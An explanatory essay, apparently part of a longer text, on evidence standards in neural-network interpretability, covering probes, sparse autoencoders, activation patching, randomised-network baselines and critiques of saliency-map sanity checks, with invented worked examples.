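# Case studies and sanity checks in interpretability research

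## What an example can do in an interpretability paper

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, by examining their internal computation as well as their answers. Engineers choose how a network trains but don't write the rules it ends up following, so researchers have to work those rules out afterwards from an enormous quantity of numbers. They rely on worked examples to report their findings, such as a sentence with certain words highlighted or a component that seems to do one recognisable job. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in that field, warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises the worry of cherry-picking (showing favourable examples without saying how the authors chose them or how many others they tried).

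Whether having few examples is a fault depends on what they are for. If an example only explains an idea, sample size doesn't matter. Telling the uses apart takes some knowledge of the field's basic tools, which one small example can introduce.

### The basic tools

A language model is a network that reads text and predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). Such a model usually closes the quotation marks it opens, so it must somehow keep track of whether the current text is inside a quotation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined the units of an older kind of network by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths. The model below and its numbers are invented.

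For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that someone has proposed as representing a concept, such as "this token is inside a quotation". Real lists have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what a direction is. Suppose the proposed direction is (0.6, 0.8). If a token inside a quotation has the activations (3, 4), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A token outside a quotation with the activations (4, −3) gives 0, so the feature is active on the first token and inactive on the second. Researchers look for directions because a single unit may respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common.

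The quickest way to look for such a direction is a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from the activations. The researcher labels a few thousand tokens as inside or outside a quotation, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. A high score means that the activations contain the information, but not necessarily that the model uses it.

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no list of concepts to start from. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

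$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Each $d$ is the direction of one feature, and each $z$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and active features, so nearly all the $z$'s are zero. One token's activation might be 5 times the quotation direction plus 2 times a direction for French text, and almost nothing else. The dictionaries are big. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 73,728 features to rewrite activations of 2,304 numbers, with the number of features active at once set at levels from 80 to 320. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model has to name each one by reading the texts on which it is active.

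Probes and SAEs describe activations, but to find out what a component does, researchers interfere with it. One way is *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising the component, such as by setting its output to zero. If the model then stops closing quotations, for example, the component was necessary for that behaviour, at least on the texts the researcher tried.

*Activation patching* means replacing an activation from one run with that from another and measuring the change in output. Run the model on a sentence that opens a quotation (the clean run), then on the same sentence without the opening mark (the corrupted run). Score each run by how strongly the model prefers a closing quotation mark to a full stop as the next token. Suppose that the clean run scores 4 and the corrupted run −2. Now repeat the corrupted run, but copy in a single component's activation from the clean run. The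 score rises to 3. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of component $k$ as

$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{corrupted run with } k \text{ patched}) - F(\text{corrupted run})$$

where $F$ is the score. Here that is 3 − (−2) = 5, out of a gap of 6 between the two runs, so this one activation is enough to restore most of the behaviour. Researchers who do this for many components may end up proposing a *circuit*, a set of components that carry out a behaviour together. In this model it might consist of one component that responds to the opening mark, another that passes the information on to later tokens, and a last one that raises the score of the closing mark.

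Each of these tools yields a number that is easy to overinterpret. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on evidence standards, distinguishes four claims that people often conflate, none of which guarantees the next: information is present in a network, an analysis attributes an effect to that information, interfering with it changes the output, and the network uses it.

Even a successful patch can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, constructs an example with two coordinates in the activation. The first holds information about the input, but the network doesn't use it. The second is normally inactive, but changing it would change the output. The patch moves information from the first into the second. The output then changes as the researcher predicted, even though the unmodified network doesn't produce its output that way.

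### Three uses of the same picture

Suppose a paper on the quotation feature prints a page from a novel and shades each token by how active the feature is on it. The dialogue is dark and the narration is white. The picture's contribution depends on what else the authors did.

An example may be an *illustration*, which conveys an idea but isn't offered as evidence. For instance, it may show the reader what "a feature for being inside a quotation" could mean. The writer can pick the clearest page available or make one up, as with the two-number activations above.

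An example may be part of a *sanity check*, a quick test that a method or result should pass if it is not broken. To check a feature that seems to respond to quotations, researchers run the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, which has learned nothing about quotations. If this produces a feature with equally neat shading, the neatness doesn't come from anything the model learned. Lan and colleagues list random models, scrambled labels and shuffled weights as the usual comparisons, and describe running none of them as a common pitfall in the field.

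Or the page may be part of the evidence in a *case study*, an in-depth investigation of one bounded instance that uses several lines of evidence and tests rival explanations. Here the researchers study only this feature in this model. They search for quotations on which the feature is inactive, and they ablate and patch it. Above all, they look for other explanations for the shading. Perhaps the feature responds to chatty language, or to any quotation mark within the last twenty tokens. Dialogue in a novel is chatty and short, so it fits either explanation as well as the original one. The researchers can test both with a long quotation from a statute, where the language is stiff and the later tokens are far from the opening mark.

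These are working definitions, because interpretability has no agreed standard to take them from. Lan and colleagues say researchers are still formulating what good standards would be, and Barez and colleagues describe the field's scope and standards as still evolving.

### What social scientists mean by a case study

The definition of a case study comes from social science, where people have argued over it for decades. In *Case Studies*, a review of the method, the political scientist Levy (2008) finds no consensus, but the definitions overlap a good deal. Gerring (2004), in *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?*, settles on the intensive study of a single unit with the aim of generalising to a larger set. Levy reports a similar definition by George and Bennett, for whom a case is an instance of a class of events, and concludes that we should ask of any case study, "what is this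 a case of?" The quotation feature, for example, could be a case of what SAEs find in general, or of how language models keep track of unfinished structures such as open brackets. The first reading calls for a comparison with other SAE features, and the second for a comparison with brackets. If a paper doesn't specify a reading, its audience can't tell what else the result bears on.

*Case Research*, a textbook chapter, adds the use of several methods of data collection. It also separates case research from the case descriptions that business schools use to start classroom discussions, a distinction close to the one between a case study and an illustration. Levy requires an explanation of a case to fit the evidence better than the leading alternatives do. Lan and colleagues describe rival explanations in interpretability, where two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about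 the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found both partly right, though differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare.

The lack of experimental control in the social-science definition does not carry over to interpretability. In *Case Research*, the investigator studies a phenomenon in its natural setting and, without that control, can draw only weak conclusions about cause. A network is much easier to experiment on than a firm or a war, because the researcher can rerun it on any text and change one component while holding everything else fixed. A case study in interpretability therefore has less reason to stop at description.

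In social science, Levy calls a case study "illustrative" when it is too short to explain a case fully or to test a proposition. It is meant to give readers a feel for an argument, or to show that at least one relevant case exists. Levy classes these studies as "plausibility probes" (unrelated to the probes above), a kind of pilot study done before an expensive test. Levy observes that researchers often invoke this category, which one colleague called "a cop-out", to make a case study look legitimate when they haven't thought through its purpose.

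An example can illustrate an idea or show that something exists, and the two purposes should be kept separate because the second involves a claim, if a small one. An author who prints the shaded page to establish that at least one model contains a quotation feature has to show that the feature is genuine.

### How authors use the label

In practice, readers can infer little about a study from the words "case study". Researchers in translation studies often use the phrase in their titles but seldom explain what makes a study qualify, so nobody in the field can tell what is *not* a case study.

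Software engineers have measured how often the label "case study" is misused. *Insights Towards Better Case Study Reporting in Software Engineering* (Rico, 2024) reports an analysis by Wohlin and Rainer of articles that cite the guidelines for case studies. Only about 50% of the studies labelled as case studies were case studies, and about 40% were better described as small-scale evaluations. Rico then applied Wohlin and Rainer's checklist to ten recent conference papers. Five were clearly case studies, three were small-scale evaluations, one was doubtful and one was definitely something else. Rico doesn't claim that these ten papers represent the field, so they can't confirm the percentages, but they are consistent with the larger analysis. *Empirical Formal Methods* (2022), a set of guidelines for a neighbouring field, describes a misuse that readers of interpretability papers will recognize,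 in which authors apply a technique to one specific case to show how it works and call the result a case study.

Interpretability papers also blur the differences between kinds of examples. The style guide of the survey by Barez and colleagues reserves one type of coloured box for "concrete illustrations, worked examples, or case studies". That is reasonable in a survey, where all three help to teach, but readers can't tell from the box that they might differ as evidence.

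*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is a clearer example, because it uses both "case study" and "sanity check" for the same experiments. In "Case Study #1", Korznikov and colleagues build artificial activations from 3,200 features they chose, and test whether SAEs recover those features. In "Case Study #2", they compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which they froze some parts at random values. The frozen versions scored nearly as well on the standard measures. The paper calls these versions a "minimal sanity check" and the comparison a "null test".

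Both experiments are sanity checks by the definitions here, because each gives the method a test that a working method should pass, and neither studies one instance in depth. The word "quick" in the definition of a sanity check describes the question better than the work, since neither experiment was small. The second covered three kinds of SAE at five levels of sparsity, with further runs on a second language model, and each SAE took about twelve hours to train.

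### How far a result should move belief

If the label doesn't fix the weight of a result, something else must. A result supports a claim to the extent that the result would be unlikely if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result if the claim is true})}{P(\text{result if the claim is false})}$$

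In an invented example, a researcher thinks a new method for finding features is 50% likely to work. A working method passes a weak check 95% of the time, and a broken one passes 60% of the time. Out of 100 working and 100 broken methods, 95 working and 60 broken ones would pass, so a pass should raise the researcher's confidence to 95/155, or 61%. Only 5 working methods would fail, along with 40 broken ones, so a failure should lower it to 5/45, or 11%. The check is well worth running because a failure is strong evidence that the method is broken. A pass raises confidence by only 11 points, since most broken methods pass too.

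Suppose the claim yields a risky prediction, which comes true 80% of the time if the claim is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. The same count gives 80 successes against 5, so belief in the claim rises to 80/85, or 94%. For the quotation feature, a risky prediction might be that patching it into plain narration will make the model produce a closing quotation mark without an opening one. The prediction that the texts on which the feature is most active contain quotation marks is much safer, because a feature for dialogue or fiction would also satisfy it.

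| Invented result, starting from a belief of 50% | Chance if the claim is right | Chance if it is wrong | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check, passed | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Weak check, failed | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Risky prediction, came true | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Risky prediction, did not come true | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| Loose case study, reads convincingly | 90% | 70% | 56% |

The last row is a problem for ranking evidence by its label. A loose case study gives a plausible explanation of one instance, but its examples would have looked much the same if the explanation were wrong. It can run to twenty pages and still provide less evidence than passing the weak check. Passing a severe check, one that broken methods nearly always fail, would provide as much evidence as the risky prediction.

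Evidence from weak checks also adds up slowly. It takes six independent passes on checks like the weak one to match the single risky prediction. Such checks are rarely independent, since whatever lets a broken method pass one easy check is likely to let it pass the next.

The same reasoning explains how a single case can be strong evidence. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, recalls the demonstration in which a piece of lead and a feather fall at the same speed inside a vacuum tube. It overturned Aristotle's view that heavier things fall faster, and it did not use a random sample of objects. If Aristotle had been right, the feather would have fallen far behind the lead. For Flyvbjerg, whether a single case can support a general conclusion depends on which case it is and how the researcher chose it. Levy finds Bayesian reasoning implicit in a related practice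 among political scientists, who test a theory on a case where they expect it to fail and treat success there as especially strong support.

Studying one case in depth can similarly test a theory. Levy describes how the methodologist Donald Campbell once dismissed single-case studies as nearly worthless, but later changed his mind because one theory makes predictions about dozens of aspects of a single case. Each prediction is another chance for the theory to fail. Ablation, patching and the statute therefore strengthen a case study of the quotation feature, provided that each result could have contradicted the proposed explanation. Ten more shaded pages from the same novel would hardly test that explanation further.

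A sanity check looks for a fault in a method or result, while a case study tries to explain a particular instance in more depth. Neither these differences nor the labels determine which is stronger evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* therefore grades evidence for a stated claim in a stated setting and gives no overall score to a paper. By that standard, the shaded page, with a random network for comparison, could be good evidence that the pattern comes from what the model learned. It would be poor evidence that "inside a quotation" is the right name for the pattern, and it has no bearing on whether the model uses the feature to close its quotations.

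## How to design a sanity check

Most of the work in designing a sanity check is choosing what to compare the result with, such as the random network in the shaded page example. A bad choice can let a broken method pass or make a sound one fail.

### The procedure

Suppose a probe separates tokens inside quotations from tokens outside them with 92% accuracy, and a researcher wants to claim that the model learned to track quotations during training.

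1. Name the failure that would undermine the claim. Here, an untrained network might do as well. Even random weights mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, so a trace of the opening quotation mark could reach the probe without any learning.
2. Choose a *null model* that would expose this failure, meaning a version of the system or data that lacks the structure of interest. A copy of the network with random weights fits here, provided that it reads the same text. With different text, a difference in accuracy would have two possible causes.
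3. Write down what will count as failing before running anything. For instance, the claim fails if any of 19 random networks reaches 92%.
4. Run the identical pipeline on both, including the informal steps. A researcher who tried twelve layers and reported the best one must give each random network twelve tries as well.
5. Add a *positive control*, a test on a system whose correct answer the researcher knows in advance. One option is to add a fixed direction to a random network's activations on every token inside a quotation, and confirm that the probe finds it. Otherwise a bug that stops the probe from finding anything would look like a genuine absence.

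### Matching the null to the fault

| Null | What it removes | A fault it can expose | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | The result comes from the architecture or the input | The network learned something, but not what the paper claims |
| A network trained on shuffled labels | The link between inputs and correct answers | The explanation ignores what the network learned about the task | The explanation reflects a shortcut that predicts the correct answers |
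| Shuffled labels for the probe only | The link between activations and the property | The score comes from overfitting, or from picking the best of many runs | The probe detects something that merely accompanies the property |
| Random directions | The choice of this particular direction | Any disturbance of the same size has the same effect | The direction matters but has the wrong name |
| Control task | The property itself, but not a suspected shortcut | The probe succeeds through the shortcut | The information is present but the network doesn't use it |

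Each of these nulls has stronger and weaker versions. A researcher can randomise a whole language model, or randomise everything except its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that first represent each token. Keeping the trained embeddings makes the null harder to beat, and any remaining difference must come from what the later layers learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used both versions to test SAEs, and matched the mean and variance of the random weights to those of the trained ones.

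Random directions are often too weak a baseline. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by about 1/48, on a scale where 1 means identical. Removing a random direction will barely affect anything the network uses, so almost any direction with some role in the network will look special by comparison. A fairer baseline would be directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the proposed one, or other features from the same dictionary.

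### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score highly by memorising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which can learn that the activations for "walk" go with the label "verb" without using any information about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become an adjective wherever it occurs, and relabels the text accordingly. Grammar is no help in predicting these labels, so a probe that scores well must have memorised them word by word. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between the two scores:

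$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than probes with several layers, at similar accuracy. As Barez and colleagues explain, low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something spurious. It doesn't show that the property is missing from the activations.

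A control task can differ from the real task in difficulty as well as in meaning, and subtracting the scores mixes the two. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb in a control task, though in English it can be either. The best possible model for such a task just memorises the label of each word and predicts the most frequent label for words it hasn't seen.

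In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the selectivity results contradicted the paper's other experiments. A new kind of probe scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on the control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Selectivity relies on the assumption that activations can't contain the answer to a control task, which failed here because a control label depends only on which word it is, and activations often contain that information.

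It is better to design a control around the shortcut a probe might be using. For the quotation probe, random labels for each word would be a poor control, since the same words occur inside and outside quotations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) designs its controls around position, for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. In one control, every activation at a given position gets the same random label, which a probe can predict only from position. Another control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other pattern.

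All 50 probes at the layers in the main text beat the shuffled control. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This is good evidence that these probes detect more than position, though another shortcut could still explain the margin.

### Saliency maps and the 2018 test

The check against random weights became well known through work on image classifiers. A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the chosen class's score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. A variant called *guided backpropagation* discards negative values as it works back through the network, and its maps look more appealing.

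In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces images much like some saliency maps. They feared that such maps depended on the image and hardly at all on what the network had learned. To test this, they randomised a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 17 steps from the output layer down, and compared the new map with the original at each step. They also randomised layers one at a time, and repeated the tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

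In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained the small networks on shuffled labels until each fitted more than 95% of them. A network trained this way can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which builds a coarser map from a late layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. In the first test, their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random.

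The result for another method, *integrated gradients*, depended on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation between pixels, with and without the signs of the values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and compared the edges in the two maps. The outline of a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients map after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. The rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost at once.

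Integrated gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's brightness by an averaged gradient. In an invented example, four pixels have brightness (0, 0, 8, 9), and their averaged gradients are (1, −2, 3, −1) in the trained network and (2, 1, −2, 3) in the random one. The maps are then (0, 0, 24, −9) and (0, 0, −16, 27). Both highlight the last two pixels because only those are bright, but the signs are reversed. A researcher who ignores the signs would conclude that the map hardly depends on the network.

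### When the test misleads

The logic of the 2018 test still holds: a saliency map that doesn't depend on the network can't explain it. Researchers later criticised how the test measures that dependence, and some of its conclusions changed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map highlights it. A map from a random network may well highlight it too, so the two can match even if the method works perfectly. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso with a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided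 backpropagation now passed, and its maps highlighted the relevant object.

These tasks also serve as positive controls, since Yona and Greenfeld knew which object each network had to use. Their evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, a practice the 2018 paper warned about, although here viewers can check the maps against a known answer. They also worry that a careful version of the test is too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

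*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests of attribution maps. The first test blurs the regions that each map marks as most important and measures how far the network's score for the predicted class falls. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation clearly beat several gradient methods on this test, but it does worse than they do on the second test, which randomises the network.

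Noise does very well in the randomisation test. SSIM includes a term for how far two maps vary together. For two maps of pure static, that term is about zero, so they count as very different, which gives a good score on the test. A method that returned fresh static for every network would therefore get an excellent score and explain nothing. The test only measures whether the map changes, so passing it doesn't establish the claim that the map is right.

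The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers ignore a stretch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank whether or not the later layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that carry information around a layer, so randomising that layer hardly changes the output. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. They acknowledge that their blurring test is also imperfect, because it feeds the network images unlike any it was trained on.

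Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version, "Smooth", averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which removes much of the map's noise. Gradient methods lost the most, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. On these figures, noise explains only a small part of the gap.

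Their "Efficient" version avoids measuring similarity. It randomises the whole network and calculates how much the disorder of the map, $\xi$, increases:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\xi(\text{map from random network}) - \xi(\text{original map})}{\xi(\text{original map})}$$

If disorder rises from 2.0 to 2.5, for example, the score is 0.25. Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods that had beaten it in 2018. The repair is incomplete, because in some settings a random map still outranked real methods. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the Efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74, depending on the setting.

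Every method tested changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version of the check that Binder and colleagues recommend. That version therefore gives no reason to prefer one method over another. It can still catch a new method that is badly broken, and people still run randomisation checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises the network starting from the deepest layers and reports rank correlations, much as the 2018 paper did.

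### Dead salmon and the randomisation test

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At a significance threshold of 0.05, a thousand tests on noise yield about 50 false positives.

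Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a counterpart in the language model BERT. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

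A probe can beat random guessing even on an untrained network, because random weights still turn different words into different activations, and the probe can pick up traces of words like "awful". Random guessing is too weak a null because it uses neither the text nor any training. Beating it shows only that some information about the words survives in the activations.

The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is to compare the trained network with many random ones. Run the method on $B$ random networks and count how many, $b$, score at least as high as the trained one. Then

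$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to land at any rank among the $B + 1$ networks. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network. Without it, beating a single random network would give $p = 0$, which is absurd.

If none of 19 random networks matches the quotation probe's 92%, then $p = 1/20 = 0.05$. If one does, $p = 2/20 = 0.10$. The lowest possible value is 0.05 with 19 networks and 0.01 with 99.

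The $p$-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, since beating 19 random networks by one point or by thirty gives the same 0.05. A paper should also report the gap. If the probe scores 92% on the trained network and the random networks average 84%, training accounts for 8 points of the probe's accuracy. Compared with guessing at 50%, the same probe would seem to lead by 42 points.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 20 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the gap grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable, with much smaller effect sizes. The third probe used a different model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and here the random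 networks kept the trained embeddings. The trained network outperformed them by its final layers.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single random network that matched the trained one would push the result above the usual threshold of 0.05. Using more random networks could reveal a real difference that this experiment was too small to detect.

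Méloux and colleagues call correcting such artefacts "a very low bar". Clearing it shows only that training matters to the result. They argue that several incompatible explanations often fit the same measurements of a network. Comparison with a random network can't show which one is right, so they want researchers to test findings against competing explanations of the computation and to report how uncertain the explanation remains.

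### Choices made after seeing the result

Testing every layer of a network creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. With twelve layers and a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%, if the tests were independent. Layers of the same network aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but still likely to be well above 5%.

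The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Reaching that takes at least 239 random networks, which requires a lot of computation if each one needs its own probes. A test that requires less computation compares the trained network's highest score across layers with each random network's highest score across layers. This is a single test, so 19 random networks are enough to reach 0.05.

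Choosing the measure after seeing the results similarly weakens a sanity check. Suppose that a working method has a 95% chance of passing on any one measure of similarity and a broken one has a 20% chance. Someone who is initially 50% confident that the method works should be 83% confident after it passes on a measure fixed in advance. If the researcher instead computes four independent measures and reports the most favourable, a broken method passes at least one of them 59% of the time, and a pass should raise confidence only to 63%. Readers see the same pass in both cases unless the researcher reports all four measures.

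Thresholds are easy to move after seeing the results. A researcher who planned to require a gap of five points, finds three, and decides that three is enough has run a check that the method could hardly fail. When there is a good reason to change the rule, such as a bug in the original measure, the paper should report both the original rule and the new one, with the result under each.

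## What a passed or failed check shows: sparse autoencoders

A researcher can design a check well and still misread the result. For example, in 2025 and 2026, two groups compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with random baselines and found that the baselines often scored nearly as well. This result might mean that SAEs learn little, that the scores don't separate good SAEs from bad ones, or that the baselines are less random than they look.

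### Training and scoring an SAE

An SAE has two halves. The encoder reads an activation $x$ and computes how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder adds up the feature directions to produce a rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. In the traditional design, training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on active features. Newer designs control the number of active features in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ most active features for each token, BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

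This objective doesn't refer to concepts. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild activations from a few features is to find the features the network itself uses. They can't check this directly because nobody knows what those features are, so they rely on indirect scores.

The simplest check is reconstruction, usually measured as *explained variance*. A score of 1 means the SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always returning the average activation. An *auto-interpretability score* measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. One model writes the description from texts that activate the feature, and a second model uses it to make the predictions.

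For *sparse probing*, the researcher picks the feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and trains a probe on that feature alone. Guessing scores 0.5, as in the auto-interpretability tests below. *Causal editing* replaces the values of some features active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still completing "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

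### SAEs on random networks

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on the untrained version of each model and on two re-randomised versions, one of which kept the trained embeddings. A further control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them mainly by *fuzzing*, in which a language model is given a description of a feature and a text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks. SAE features can therefore get respectable auto-interpretability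 scores even when the underlying network has learned nothing.

At 70 million parameters, however, the randomised networks scored relatively low, and the gap between them and the trained networks narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier results that differ from theirs. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

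Features from trained and random networks differed even where their average scores matched. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, at every depth. In a random sample they print, one such feature responds to "trainers" and another to "Fest". In the trained network, activity became more spread out in later layers, and some of the widely spread features still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, descriptions tended to score worse for features that responded to more tokens.

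### SAEs with frozen parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues studied the SAE itself, first on artificial data with known features and then on a trained language model.

Each artificial activation is a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. In the constant setting, every direction is equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions overlapped by more than 0.8 with anything BatchTopK had learned. TopK's success is a positive control because it shows that an SAE could find the features in this data.

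In the more realistic long-tailed setting, some features are active once in 16 samples and others once in about 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

Those percentages give very rare and common features equal weight. Given how the frequencies were drawn, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features, so the features found by even the weaker designs account for roughly half of all activity.

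For the test on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues mainly used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder learns how to use them.
- In the *frozen encoder*, random weights largely fix which texts activate each feature. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
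- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The paper's headline comparison takes the best baseline on each measure. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.79 against 0.85 for the trained SAE on reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing. The auto-interpretability scores come from a single training run, as do the paper's comparisons across sparsity levels. The other headline scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds:

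| BatchTopK SAE, average of three runs | Reconstruction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Taking the best baseline on each measure is fair if the claim is that a high score on that measure doesn't prove the SAE learned meaningful features, because one counterexample per measure is enough. But in the table, completely random directions do much worse than trained ones on two of the three measures, so the scores together are more informative than any one of them.

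Only the soft-frozen decoder comes reasonably close throughout, and it is less random than it sounds. A direction $d$ that has an overlap of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$, so the result can overlap by about 0.6 with a feature the network really uses, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature, which is correct but doesn't rule out this weaker alignment. They also tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for an overlap of about 0.3. Reconstruction fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. So these two scores depend little on how far the directions can move,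 though even the strictest version could learn something.

### Three explanations for the small gaps

The possible explanations lead to different predictions, which other experiments can test.

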